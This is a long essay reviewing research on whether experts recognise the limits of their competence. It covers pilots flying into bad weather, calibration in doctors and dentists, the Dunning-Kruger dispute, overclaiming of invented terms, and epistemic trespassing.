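Kahneman and Klein began their joint paper expecting to disagree, since Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition and Kahneman had spent much of his studying its failures. They ended up distinguishing between noticing a broken pattern in a situation and judging whether one's own intuition is sound, which explains much of the evidence on surgeons. They regard experts' ability to recognize anomalies as a mark of real expertise, and mention physicians who realize that a case fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the true diagnosis. But they hold that people, including experts, are poor at telling a sound intuition from a faulty one, because that requires detecting patterns in their own thinking.

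Kahneman and Klein argue that an intuitive judgment comes to mind without the cues that produced it. A commander's sense that a floor is unsafe may come from hundreds of fires, while an investor's sense that a share will rise may come from a confident chief executive and a pleasant office. Both judgments may bring the same feeling of rightness, and Kahneman and Klein write that "there is no subjective marker" to distinguish the correct ones. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. For example, five reports that all repeat one unreliable source will convince a reader who does not know where they came from, because they agree.

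As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and an interview. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Figures from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but knowing how poor they were in general did not make him less confident about the next candidate. Kahneman named this the illusion of validity.

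If Kahneman and Klein are right, an expert's sense that something is wrong deserves more weight than her sense that everything is fine. A surgeon's training gives her some authority when she says that something looks wrong with a patient. If she says that everything feels fine, she may have checked the anatomy against a well-learned pattern or may simply have noticed nothing unusual, and she cannot easily tell which. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by whether the environment contains reliable cues and whether the person has had enough practice and clear enough feedback to learn them, rather than by how strong the intuition feels.

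Firefighters illustrate the second condition. Kahneman and Klein treat firefighting as a field with fairly reliable cues, in which long practice produces real skill. But they also mention crews facing a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding around the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. Those crews had never had the chance to learn how such a building behaves. If it shows the usual signs of stability until shortly before it fails, a commander who relies on his sense of what is normal will be reassured when he should not be.

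### Skilled at one task and confident at another

Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals do several tasks under one job title and are better at some than at others, which they call fractionated expertise. They draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, such as livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, and others in which they perform badly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud.

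Drawing on Klein's examples, Kahneman and Klein write that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist requests for judgments outside their area. A forecaster knows that people in other places understand the weather there better. A structural engineer knows when to send a question to a chemical engineer, or to another structural engineer who works with different materials. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people in these professions learn their limits from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

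This is the best support in their paper for the popular claim, but it is weak. They cite no study or count, so it rests on Klein's long acquaintance with these professions. It is also mostly about questions plainly outside the expert's field, which an engineer can decline without feeling out of her depth. It is harder for her to recognize that another specialist's materials are different from hers. Even within their own subject, forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail.

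In Kahneman's examples, people leave their area of competence without any cue that they have done so. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a firm will do well commercially, but clients also ask her whether its shares are cheap. That is a different question, because if public information shows that the firm will prosper, the share price should already reflect it. The two questions sound almost the same, and she reads the same accounts and uses the same vocabulary for both. No figure in the accounts looks wrong, so she sees no anomaly that would warn her. Koriat's work on the feeling of knowing suggests that she will also feel well informed, because a great deal about the firm comes to mind.

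Feedback can make it harder for professionals to notice that they have left their competence. Kahneman and Klein explain that financial professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get ample confirmation of their skill at short-term tasks, while feedback on their long-term failures is late, sparse and ambiguous. They therefore bring the confidence they earned on short-term tasks to long-term ones, where they have not shown the same skill.

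In their conclusions, Kahneman and Klein repeat the saying that true experts know when they don't know, and add that non-experts certainly do not, "whether or not they think they are" experts. This supports the popular claim less than it seems to. An analyst who prices shares is an expert on firms but not on shares. If expertise is specific to tasks, someone who leaves her competence becomes a non-expert at what she is doing, and on Kahneman and Klein's account she will not know it. The saying holds up best when a skilled person meets a strange case in her own task.

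### Pilots who fly on into bad weather

The law bars private pilots from flying in poor visibility or too close to cloud unless they have an instrument rating, a separate qualification for flying by instruments. Pilots without one must follow visual flight rules, under which they steer by looking out of the window. They sometimes fly on into bad weather anyway. Wiegmann and Goh (2000) report in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* that such flights accounted for 2.5% of the more than 14,000 accidents in American general aviation from 1990 to 1997, but about 11% of the deaths. Three-quarters of the accidents on these flights were fatal, compared with 18% of other accidents.

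Pilots may fly into bad weather because they misread it, or they may read it correctly and continue anyway. Wiegmann and Goh used a flight simulator to find out which, testing 32 pilots who had no instrument rating. Each flew a Cessna alone on a simulated trip of about an hour across Illinois. Visibility was five miles at take-off. After about 45 minutes, it fell to two miles and the cloud base dropped to 1,500 feet, putting conditions below the legal minimum for visual flight. The pilots had five minutes to turn away. Then the screen went blank and they answered questions about the weather and themselves.

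Twenty-two flew on and ten diverted.

| | Flew on | Diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 22 | 10 |
| Mean error in estimated visibility | 1.4 miles too high | 0 |
| Mean error in estimated cloud base | 2,270 feet too high | 2,210 feet too high |
| Own skill and judgment (4 = average pilot, 7 = much better) | 4.64 | 4.25 |
| Estimated chance that weather is the cause of an accident | 34% | 50% |

The pilots who diverted and those who flew on had similar flying experience. Both groups badly misjudged the height of the cloud, but those who diverted judged the visibility correctly on average, while those who flew on thought they could see well over three miles. Wiegmann and Goh concluded that many of the pilots who flew on may not have realized that conditions had fallen below the minimum. These pilots also rated their own skill more highly than the others did. They thought pilot error was a more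 likely cause of accidents in general (39%) than of an accident of their own (21%), a gap that did not appear among those who diverted.

The result favours misreading, though less firmly than the table suggests. The pilots estimated the visibility after choosing whether to fly on, so some who continued may have remembered the weather as better to justify their choice. Three of the measures together classified 87% of the pilots correctly, but Wiegmann and Goh had selected the candidate measures because these already separated the same pilots, and guessing that every pilot flew on would have been right 69% of the time. The design was also poor at detecting pressure to continue. The simulator carried no risk of death, no family was waiting at the airport, and several questions about motives concerned imaginary passengers. Most participants were student pilots, so the experiment shows more about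 how beginners miss a boundary than about how experts do.

*General Aviation Pilot Situation Assessment and Decision-Making* (Ahlstrom, Racine and colleagues, 2019) reports two larger simulations, one with 93 private pilots and the other with 95. On average, these pilots thought visibility was worse than it was, the opposite of Wiegmann and Goh's finding. The two results may be compatible, because Ahlstrom and colleagues asked about visibilities of roughly 10 to 30 nautical miles, where a pilot can be far too pessimistic and still have no reason to turn back. In the first simulation, symbols on a cockpit display changed to warn pilots when the weather at airports deteriorated. Pilots detected only 52% of the changes with one design and 62% with another, even though the researchers had made the symbols more conspicuous.

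Other evidence suggests that some pilots knowingly fly by visual rules into weather that requires instruments. *Characteristics of pilots who report deliberate versus inadvertent visual flight* (Wiggins, Hunter and colleagues, 2012) compared pilots who said they had done this on purpose with pilots who said they had done it by accident. The two groups differed in risk perception, anxiety, experience and the hazardous events they had been through. Plane & Pilot's *Understanding VFR Into IMC Accidents* quotes Wiegmann himself as saying that investigators often find "willful disregard for the regulations and cues". But most of these accidents kill the pilot, so investigators must often infer what he noticed from what he did, and the flight path is much the same whether he missed the danger or ignored it.

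Both failures evidently occur and call for different remedies, but existing studies do not show how common each is. Better weather displays may help a pilot who misreads the sky. In the second simulation by Ahlstrom and colleagues, a line on the display that helped pilots keep track of nearby weather improved their awareness of it. Such a line will do little for a pilot who reads the weather correctly but flies on to get home. Wiegmann and Goh's findings also suggest that the two failures can combine, because a pilot who thinks well of his own skill and sees little danger in weather has less reason to look at it closely.

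Bad weather can be hard to recognize as an anomaly because it often develops gradually. Each minute looks much like the one before, so there may be no moment at which a clear expectation fails. At night, pilots may also fly into cloud because darkness hides it. Aherne, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied professional air-ambulance pilots in *Pilot decision making in weather-related night fatal helicopter emergency medical service accidents*. In night accidents under visual flight rules in such conditions, fatal outcomes were more than nine times higher for pilots with less than six years in that job. That suggests experience protects pilots, but Udo-Imeh, in *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, cautions that nearly all the research has used simulators and that it remains unclear which kinds of experience help in real bad weather.

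## Whether knowing more helps experts see what they do not know

Experience seems to protect pilots in bad weather, but more knowledge could either improve or worsen people's sense of what they do not know. An expert has clearer expectations than a novice, so she has more chances to notice that something is wrong. But she also has more related facts to recall, which on Koriat's account can make her feel she knows an answer when she does not. Researchers have tried to find out which effect is stronger by asking experts and non-experts the same questions about the experts' subject.

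### Confidence in right and wrong answers

*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts with non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to a surgeon's commentary on the study, *'Trust Me, I'm an Expert'* (Dinerstein, 2024), the researchers chose the experts by title or degree and recruited the non-experts online. Everyone answered questions on the subject and rated their confidence in each answer as a percentage.

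One climate question was whether the air has warmed by about 3.1 °C in the past 100 years. It has warmed much less. A statistics question was whether a result of p = 0.03 means that the null hypothesis, usually the assumption that there is no real effect, has a 3% chance of being true. This is false, because p = 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis were true, results at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time. An investment question concerned someone who buys $1,000 of stock with $500 of their own money and $500 borrowed, then sells after the price has halved. The investor has nothing left, because the $500 from the sale goes to the lender.

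The experts were less overconfident than the non-experts overall, and more confident in their right answers. But they were as confident as the non-experts in their wrong answers, and sometimes more so. Their resolution (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) was about as low as the non-experts'. Dinerstein adds that the results did not change when Han and Dunning defined expertise by years of experience.

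It may seem odd that experts can be less overconfident overall and yet surer of their mistakes. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the study, explains in its summary that the experts simply got more answers right. Hypothetical figures for 100 questions show how this works:

| | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 60 |
| Confidence when right | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence when wrong | 80% | 70% |
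| Mean confidence | 88% | 76% |
| Overconfidence (mean confidence minus share right) | 8 points | 16 points |

The expert is half as overconfident as the non-expert, but she is more confident in her wrong answers. Suppose that their confidence in each answer is exactly as the table shows, and that both consult a colleague whenever it is below 75%. The non-expert would then ask about all 40 of his wrong answers, while the expert's 20 would go unchecked because she would not ask about any of them.

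The finding on resolution may be slightly unfair to experts, because the highest possible resolution depends on the share of right answers. It is 0.16 for the expert in the table and 0.24 for the non-expert, so a score of 0.02 would be an eighth of the expert's maximum but only a twelfth of the non-expert's. Still, an expert with such a low score could not rely on her confidence to pick out the answers that need checking.

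Experts and non-experts also make different mistakes. Someone who has never studied statistics may guess at the question about p = 0.03 and say that he is guessing. Someone who learned the wrong definition as a student will answer firmly. Experts probably guess less often, so a larger share of their mistakes will come from questions with an attractive wrong answer. Han and Dunning write that expertise "conceals awareness of what one does not know", but this difference in mistakes could make experts surer of their wrong answers even if expertise has not made them less self-critical. Either way, an expert who gives a client a wrong answer still gives it with confidence.

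### Easy questions and hard ones

The hard-easy effect also complicates comparisons of experts with non-experts. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, because their confidence usually varies less than their accuracy. For example, if people average 75% confidence on every quiz, they are underconfident by 15 points when they get 90% right on an easy quiz and overconfident by 20 points when they get 55% right on a hard one.

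Experts find a quiz on their own subject easier than other people do, so they would look less overconfident even if they had no more insight into their own knowledge than anyone else. Dinerstein reports that when Han and Dunning accounted for difficulty, the experts were no longer better calibrated and showed "greater overconfidence than citizens".

Some of the hard-easy effect arises because stated confidence can only range from 0% to 100%. A person who gets every question right therefore cannot be overconfident, and one who gets every question wrong cannot be underconfident. Chance also contributes, because any set of questions that people mostly missed will include some they had good reason to expect to get right, and their confidence on those will look excessive afterwards.

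Questions can also be hard for different reasons. Most people can't name the capital of an obscure province, and they know they can't. Other questions are hard because a wrong answer comes readily to mind. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the transcript of a talk and conversation, gives an example of this second kind. When asked in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun, Americans were about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly said winter. If experts mostly find questions hard for this second reason, a correction for difficulty will make them look worse than if they were equally ignorant but had no answer in mind.

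The uncorrected figures are the relevant ones for a client with an ordinary question, because the expert will usually find it easy. The claim that experts know when a question is beyond their competence concerns questions that they find hard. The corrected figures are more relevant to those questions, and they do not support the claim.

### Doctors and dentists

Doctors offer a clear example of confidence that hardly changes with difficulty. Researchers gave 118 general internists in the United States four written cases, two easier and two more difficult. The physicians received the patient's history first, then the physical examination findings, then the test results, as they would in a clinic. After each stage they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

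The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their mean confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If those ratings are read as 72% and 64%, the physicians were overconfident by about 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones. This drop in accuracy occurred within general internal medicine, the field they practise every day.

Physicians asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, so they may have sensed a problem that their confidence ratings barely reflected. But the more confident they were, the fewer additional tests they requested. Four cases are a small sample, and a doctor with a real patient, unlike one reading a case on a screen, can watch what happens next. Still, accuracy fell from 55% to 6%, a drop so large that physicians who could sense the limits of their competence should have noticed it.

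Longer training does not seem to solve the problem. An earlier study gave sets of nine difficult cases, drawn from a total of 36, to 216 people at three levels of clinical experience. Across those levels, the relationship between confidence and correctness was modest at best. A separate analysis of resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) found a correlation of only 0.16 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

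Confidence was more informative in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (Ali, Zahra and colleagues, 2025), a study of 71 dentists and 181 students. Participants saw a photograph and a short history for each of seven patients, chose one of five diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
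| Hairy tongue (harmless) | 70% | 7.2 |
| Pyogenic granuloma (a benign growth) | 63% | 7.0 |
| Oral cancer | 63% | 6.7 |
| Leukoplakia (a white patch that may precede cancer) | 60% | 6.6 |
| Lichen planus (an inflammation) | 55% | 6.9 |
| Shingles | 54% | 6.1 |
| Facial nerve palsy | 35% | 6.3 |

Ali and colleagues found that each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.265, after adjusting for differences between cases and between participants. At that rate, someone whose diagnoses were right half the time at a confidence of 5 would be right about 72% of the time at a confidence of 9. Confidence is therefore useful information, though a 28% error rate at such high confidence would still be worrying in a clinic.

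Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the palsy case. When one side of the face is paralysed, the healthy muscles pull the mouth towards their own side, so a hasty observer may think that side is the damaged one. Most participants recognized the palsy, but some chose the wrong side. Participants were slightly more confident about this case than about shingles, which they diagnosed far more accurately. Koriat found the same pattern with misleading word pairs, where people felt confident in wrong answers that came to mind easily.

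Ali and colleagues also found that people who were confident about one case tended to be confident about the others, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.73. A person's stated confidence therefore depends partly on the lesion and partly on the person. Participants over 35 were more accurate on every case, and their advantage was largest on the palsy. Experience seems to have reduced errors, but every age group was still much more confident about the palsy than its accuracy justified. The study is limited evidence about experienced dentists because most participants were students and the researchers recruited through their own professional network.

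### Better guesses and narrower ranges

Experts often answer with a range, as when an engineer estimates that repairs will take between four and six weeks. People can respond to their own ignorance by widening the range, so it reveals something that a percentage does not. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Half of the 40 questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. The researchers told participants to expect about four of their 40 ranges to miss the true figure.

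When the answer was a percentage, such as the share of the university's students who were graduate students, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The middle of the experts' ranges was closer to the truth, which shows that they knew more, but their ranges were also narrower, so they missed the truth about as often as the novices' did.

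A range contains the truth when

|t − m| ≤ g / 2

where t is the true value, m the midpoint of the range and g its width. Suppose the true figure is 40%. A novice who says "45% to 75%" has a midpoint of 60, so he is off by 20 points with only 15 to spare on either side. An expert who says "42.5% to 57.5%" is off by 10 points with 7.5 to spare. She has halved both the error and the width, and she misses too. Had she kept the novice's width, her range would have run from 35% to 65% and contained the truth.

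When the answer was a quantity, such as the number of undergraduates, experts did somewhat better, with 43% against 36%. Their midpoints were again closer to the truth, but this time their ranges were not reliably narrower. McKenzie and colleagues think the difference arose because students struggled with the industry questions, whose answers averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions. Students may not have been able to make their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

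The experiment partly supports the claim that people know their limits. On the percentage questions, each group gave wider ranges than the other on the subject it knew less about, so people recognized that they knew less. But both groups set their ranges far too narrow on both subjects. A listener could have used the widths to tell which group knew more, but would have greatly overestimated how often either group was right.

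Other professionals have similar records. McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialists in advertising, petroleum and money management gave 90% or 95% ranges that contained the truth only 40% to 60% of the time. Currency experts predicted exchange rates better than informed novices, but their 90% ranges were no more reliable. Auditors did much better, and their 98% ranges contained the truth 93% of the time. But the experimenters had trained the auditors in stating probabilities and let them revise their answers, so their success may have had little to do with their knowledge of auditing.

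People expect experts to do better than this. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students, who predicted that experts' ranges would contain the truth about 75% of the time and novices' ranges 48%. The students were nearly right about the novices. They also correctly expected experts' ranges to be narrower and closer to the truth, but they did not foresee that the narrowness would cancel almost all the benefit of being closer.

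### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

The belief that experts judge themselves well is the counterpart of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill greatly overestimate their performance. David Dunning and Justin Kruger described the effect in 1999 and argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they would need to see their own mistakes. Someone who does not know the rules of grammar, for example, cannot use them to check a sentence.

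Patton and Dunning describe data from about 1,100 trainees who finished a rotation in obstetrics and gynaecology. Those who earned a D or an F in the exam thought they had earned a B or a B minus. The best trainees slightly underestimated their grades.

Critics reply that this pattern can appear even when weak performers are no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose everyone in a class guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, who are really at about the 12th percentile on average, would overestimate themselves by about 48 points, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 28. The graph would show the same pattern, although nobody in the class has any insight into their own rank.

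Luck can produce a similar result. A student who usually scores 60 may score 50 on a bad day, estimate her score as 60, and seem to overrate herself by 10 points. Low scorers include many unlucky students like her, and high scorers include many lucky ones who seem to underrate themselves.

Dunning replies in Patton and Dunning that researchers have used established methods to correct for this problem when studying the effect. One method is to group people by their score on one test and compare their self-estimates with their score on another, since bad luck on the first test should not carry over to the second. This corrects for luck, but everyone might still just be guessing "a bit above average". To test that, researchers need to know whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which a single estimate of a grade cannot show.

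Chess ratings depend on many games, so luck affects them less than it affects an exam. Dunning mentions a recent study in which players believed that their official rating understated their true ability, by up to 180 points on average. Under the standard rating formula, a player who really was 180 points stronger than an opponent would expect to win

1 / (1 + 10^(−180/400)) ≈ 0.74

or 74% of the available points. Players thus overrated themselves considerably despite having a published number that summarized their results.

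Not every study finds overconfidence. Hall and Smith (2025), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain’t Much*, studied undergraduates in an introductory political science course. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports that the average gap between students' estimated and actual standing did not differ reliably from zero in any of eleven semesters. This average cannot show whether weak students overrate themselves, because strong students who underrate themselves would cancel them out. Hall and Smith suggest that the disagreement with earlier research may come from how researchers measure confidence.

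Dunning and Kruger's explanation of why unskilled people overrate themselves, even if correct, does not imply that skilled people will notice their own mistakes. A physician with excellent general knowledge may lack the one fact that would show that a diagnosis is wrong. She then cannot catch the error, just as someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar cannot check a sentence, and her knowledge of other diseases may only make her more confident.

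### Claims to know things that do not exist

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people about things that nobody can know. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and Dunning did this in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The researchers had made up the other three: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit".

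The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. The link was also specific to the subject. People who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed particularly in biology, which suggests that a general habit of boasting does not fully explain the result.

Some people might still have bluffed to look consistent with their own ratings. In another experiment, the researchers warned 49 participants that some of the terms did not exist, which gave bluffers a reason to be careful. Those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim familiarity with made-up terms such as "meta-toxins".

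The researchers tested whether feeling like an expert causes overclaiming by giving people an easy geography quiz, a very difficult one, or none. The easy quiz made people feel more knowledgeable about American geography. People who took it then claimed more knowledge of places that do not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, than the other groups did.

The experiments mainly concern people who feel like experts, and an easy geography quiz can produce that feeling without increasing their knowledge. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, took the research to show that experts can find it difficult to recognize when they are outside their competence, which is more than the experiments establish.

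Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found the opposite effect for real knowledge, with people overclaiming less the more they knew about a subject. They pooled 17 of their own studies, compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology, and ran an experiment that changed how much people knew. The protection was modest, and it was greatest among people who considered themselves experts.

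The two results are consistent if knowledge and the feeling of expertise have opposite effects. Doctors who rate their knowledge more highly would then tend to say they recognize more invented terms than equally knowledgeable colleagues do, while doctors who know more would tend to say they recognize fewer than colleagues who rate themselves the same. But learning a subject usually also raises people's opinion of their knowledge, which may offset part of the benefit of knowing more.

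In a later paper, *When do people claim to know the unknowable?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found across seven studies that people claimed more knowledge of invented terms when these appeared among familiar ones (summarized in the journal's newsletter, OBHDP 2025). For example, people claimed to know the invented term "reversed index" better when it was listed with "bond" and "debt" than with "hurdle rate" and "realized volatility". Apparently, people who recognized most of the list concluded that they knew the subject, and so assumed that they must know the invented term too.

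This effect could weaken experts' protection against overclaiming. A finance professor recognizes "hurdle rate" as easily as "bond", so nearly any list of real terms from her field will look familiar to her. Experts normally work in the same conditions that led ordinary people to overclaim in these studies.

### After a first course

Students on a first course gain a little knowledge and often a lot of confidence. Atir and Dunning studied such students in *Learning More Than You Can Know*. INFORMS's *Students Leave Intro Courses Thinking They Know More Than They Do* (2025) reports that students claimed 56% more knowledge of invented financial terms after a semester of introductory finance, compared with an 8% increase among students taking a course on another subject. When offered incentives, the finance students also expressed more confidence that they could answer questions about these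 terms.

Atir and Dunning found the same effect in a course on psychology and law, where students still overclaimed more two years later than they had before the course. Students choose their courses, so the two classes may have differed in other ways. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned people to a short lesson on GPS or another topic. Those who had studied GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the lesson had not covered, even after the researchers controlled for their test scores.

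Part of the explanation is that students start to feel like experts. Atir and Dunning also propose that a course teaches people just enough about how a subject works to guess what an unfamiliar term might mean. A student who has learned what an index is and what it means to reverse a trade can invent a sensible meaning for "reversed index". The student may then mistake this guess for something they were taught.

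Beginners can gain confidence without becoming overconfident. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) reports three experiments in which people read an introduction to natural selection. Their confidence rose in line with what they had learned. Warnings that the topic was complex made no difference, but a test with feedback before reading improved calibration. Atir and Dunning may have found otherwise because they asked students about things their courses had never taught, whereas these readers judged their understanding of the topic they had just read about.

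Confidence may also change as people continue to learn. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) describes experiments in which people learned to diagnose imaginary "zombie diseases" from symptoms. They did not start out overconfident, but after a few attempts they had formed elaborate, mistaken theories and their confidence surged. With more attempts they discovered some of their mistakes, and their confidence levelled off while their performance slowly improved, but later their confidence began to rise again.

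Overclaiming might follow a similar path, rising after a first course and falling once people know the subject well. That would reconcile the research on courses with the finding that real expertise protects people from overclaiming, but the evidence comes from different people at different stages, not from studies that followed students into professional life.

### Invented terms and plausible mistakes

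Experts are somewhat better than novices at rejecting invented terms, but they are at least as confident in their wrong answers as novices are in theirs. These findings need not conflict, because rejecting an invented term and doubting a wrong answer are probably separate skills that rely on different signals.

A cardiologist who reads the name of an invented heart drug can notice that nothing comes to mind and infer that the drug is not real, because she would have heard of it. A medical student cannot make this inference because there are many real drugs he has never heard of. But when the cardiologist makes a wrong diagnosis, that diagnosis has come to mind, probably along with several facts that support it, so she cannot detect her mistake in the same way.

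Atir and colleagues found that knowledgeable people judged more automatically whether they knew a term, and that more automatic judgments went with less false familiarity. Less knowledgeable people deliberated more and may have convinced themselves that they recognized terms that did not exist. This fits the idea that experts quickly sense when a term is missing from memory. That speed would not help them catch a plausible mistake, which also comes to mind quickly.

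Some evidence suggests that these are different abilities, but they are not wholly separate. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that a feeling of knowledge may cause both. The experiments also use different tasks. In one kind, people rate how familiar a term is, and in the other they choose an answer and say how likely it is to be right. A stronger test would be to give the same experts both tasks and check whether those who reject the most invented terms are also the least confident in their wrong answers.

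Selection could produce the same contrast even if experts used a single signal for everything. Dunning describes an experiment in which people judged whether scientific headlines were true. People who knew more science were somewhat better at recognizing true headlines, but their greatest advantage was in rejecting false ones. An expert probably rejects many of her own false ideas in the same way before she answers. If she catches 95 out of every 100, her wrong answers will all come from the five that seemed right to her, and a researcher who measures her confidence in those answers will not see the mistakes that her knowledge prevented.

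## How experts judge questions from another field

When Han and Dunning tested experts on their own subjects, the questions gave the experts no sign that they might be wrong. Experts should more easily recognize the risk in a question from another field, because they know they never trained in it. Yet some very accomplished people have spoken confidently about subjects they never studied. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in such cases and how often. Studies of doctors, economists and forecasters allow some comparison of experts inside and outside their fields.

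### Epistemic trespassing

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found no such benefits, and Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses Pauling as an example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence.

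Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which may be much narrower than an academic discipline. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. An expert can still be wrong, and Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day although many of Newton's views were mistaken. A title alone does not make someone an expert, because it shows social standing and not necessarily competence.

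Someone who judges a question from another field may lack the evidence, the skills or both. A statistician who reads about a drug trial may be able to analyse its data without knowing that four earlier trials failed. A journalist who has read all five reports may be unable to tell which trials were sound. Ballantyne objects to either of them holding a confident opinion on the question, but not to their looking into it. He argues that anyone who realizes that they lack evidence or skills has a reason to lower their confidence.

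This advice helps only people who realize that they are trespassing, and Ballantyne predicts that many will not. He extrapolates this from research on the Dunning-Kruger effect, which concerns people who perform badly at a task, not people who excel at one thing and attempt another.

Pauling is also a doubtful example of an expert who failed to notice that he had left his field. Medical researchers told him publicly that he was wrong, so he must have known that he was contradicting specialists. He apparently believed that he was right. Someone can know that a subject belongs to another profession and still misjudge how likely they are to be right about it. To know their limits, experts must also judge that likelihood well.

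### Questions that belong to several fields

Experts may not notice that they have left their own field when they answer what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists, oceanographers and other scientists can all use their own methods to study what caused the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, but none of their fields has everything needed to answer the question.

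A question can become hybridized, meaning that it comes to require expertise from more than one field, while someone is working on it. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly by analysing concepts and inventing thought experiments. Neuroscientists and psychologists later ran experiments that seemed to bear on whether people choose freely. A philosopher who had written about free will throughout her career could therefore end up outside her competence while still working on the same question.

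Ballantyne describes trespassing as "quite common", but he did not count cases. He argues that questions spanning several fields are now widespread and that few researchers have expertise in all the relevant fields. One exception he mentions is the philosopher Al Mele, who learned enough of the science to judge what it implied about free will. Other philosophers could limit themselves to a narrower question, such as whether free will is compatible with a world in which earlier events determine later ones. But researchers have also run experiments on people's intuitions about that question, so philosophers may not be able to answer it alone either.

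An expert who knows she is trespassing on another field may have a good defence. She may have reason to think the other field has nothing useful to contribute, as most scientists think about astrology. But outsiders easily dismiss fields they do not understand, and it can take a lot of study to show that a field is worthless. She may instead believe that the evidence from her own field settles the question, but then she should be able to explain why well-informed people still disagree. Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that her skills carry over to the other field.

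### Whether skills carry over

Psychologists call this carrying over "transfer" and have studied it for more than a century. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment, a repeat of one from 1908, in which boys fired air guns at a target under water. Light bends at the surface, so the target was not where it appeared to be. The experimenters explained this to some of the boys. When they changed the depth of the target, those boys needed fewer shots than the others to hit it.

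The new task differed from the old one only in the depth of the water. People often fail to transfer what they know when the setting changes more than that. Children in Brazil could do the arithmetic needed to sell corn and peanuts in the street but failed at similar problems with pencil and paper at school. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine could not solve one about warfare that had the same underlying structure.

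An experiment with historians suggests that skill may decline gradually with distance from an expert's own field. Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain a battle of the American Revolution from fragmentary and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still did better than the students. They examined each witness's perspective and intentions, which is useful for any period. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, likewise write that experts' skills are less likely to transfer the further they go from their own field.

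People can also apply a skill to a problem it does not fit, which is more worrying for the claim that experts recognize when they leave their competence. Researchers asked middle-school students how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three-quarters gave a number. One who answered 36 explained, "This was an easy one, I only had to add." The question resembled the sums he usually did, so he answered quickly and felt no difficulty.

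These experiments show that expertise may not carry over to another field, and the captain's age problem shows how a person can fail to notice this. None of them measured how confident experts were outside their own field or how often experienced professionals make that mistake.

### Overlapping fields and useful outsiders

Ballantyne treats crossing into another field as suspect unless the expert can justify it. This may be too strict, because many fields overlap. Kidney specialists and pharmacists both learn how drugs affect the kidneys, so a kidney specialist has good reason to object if a pharmacist recommends a dose that would harm a patient with kidney failure, even though she could not do the rest of the pharmacist's job. Similarly, an electrician may tell an architect that a planned wall leaves no room for the cables. Teams would work badly if specialists never commented on each other's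 work.

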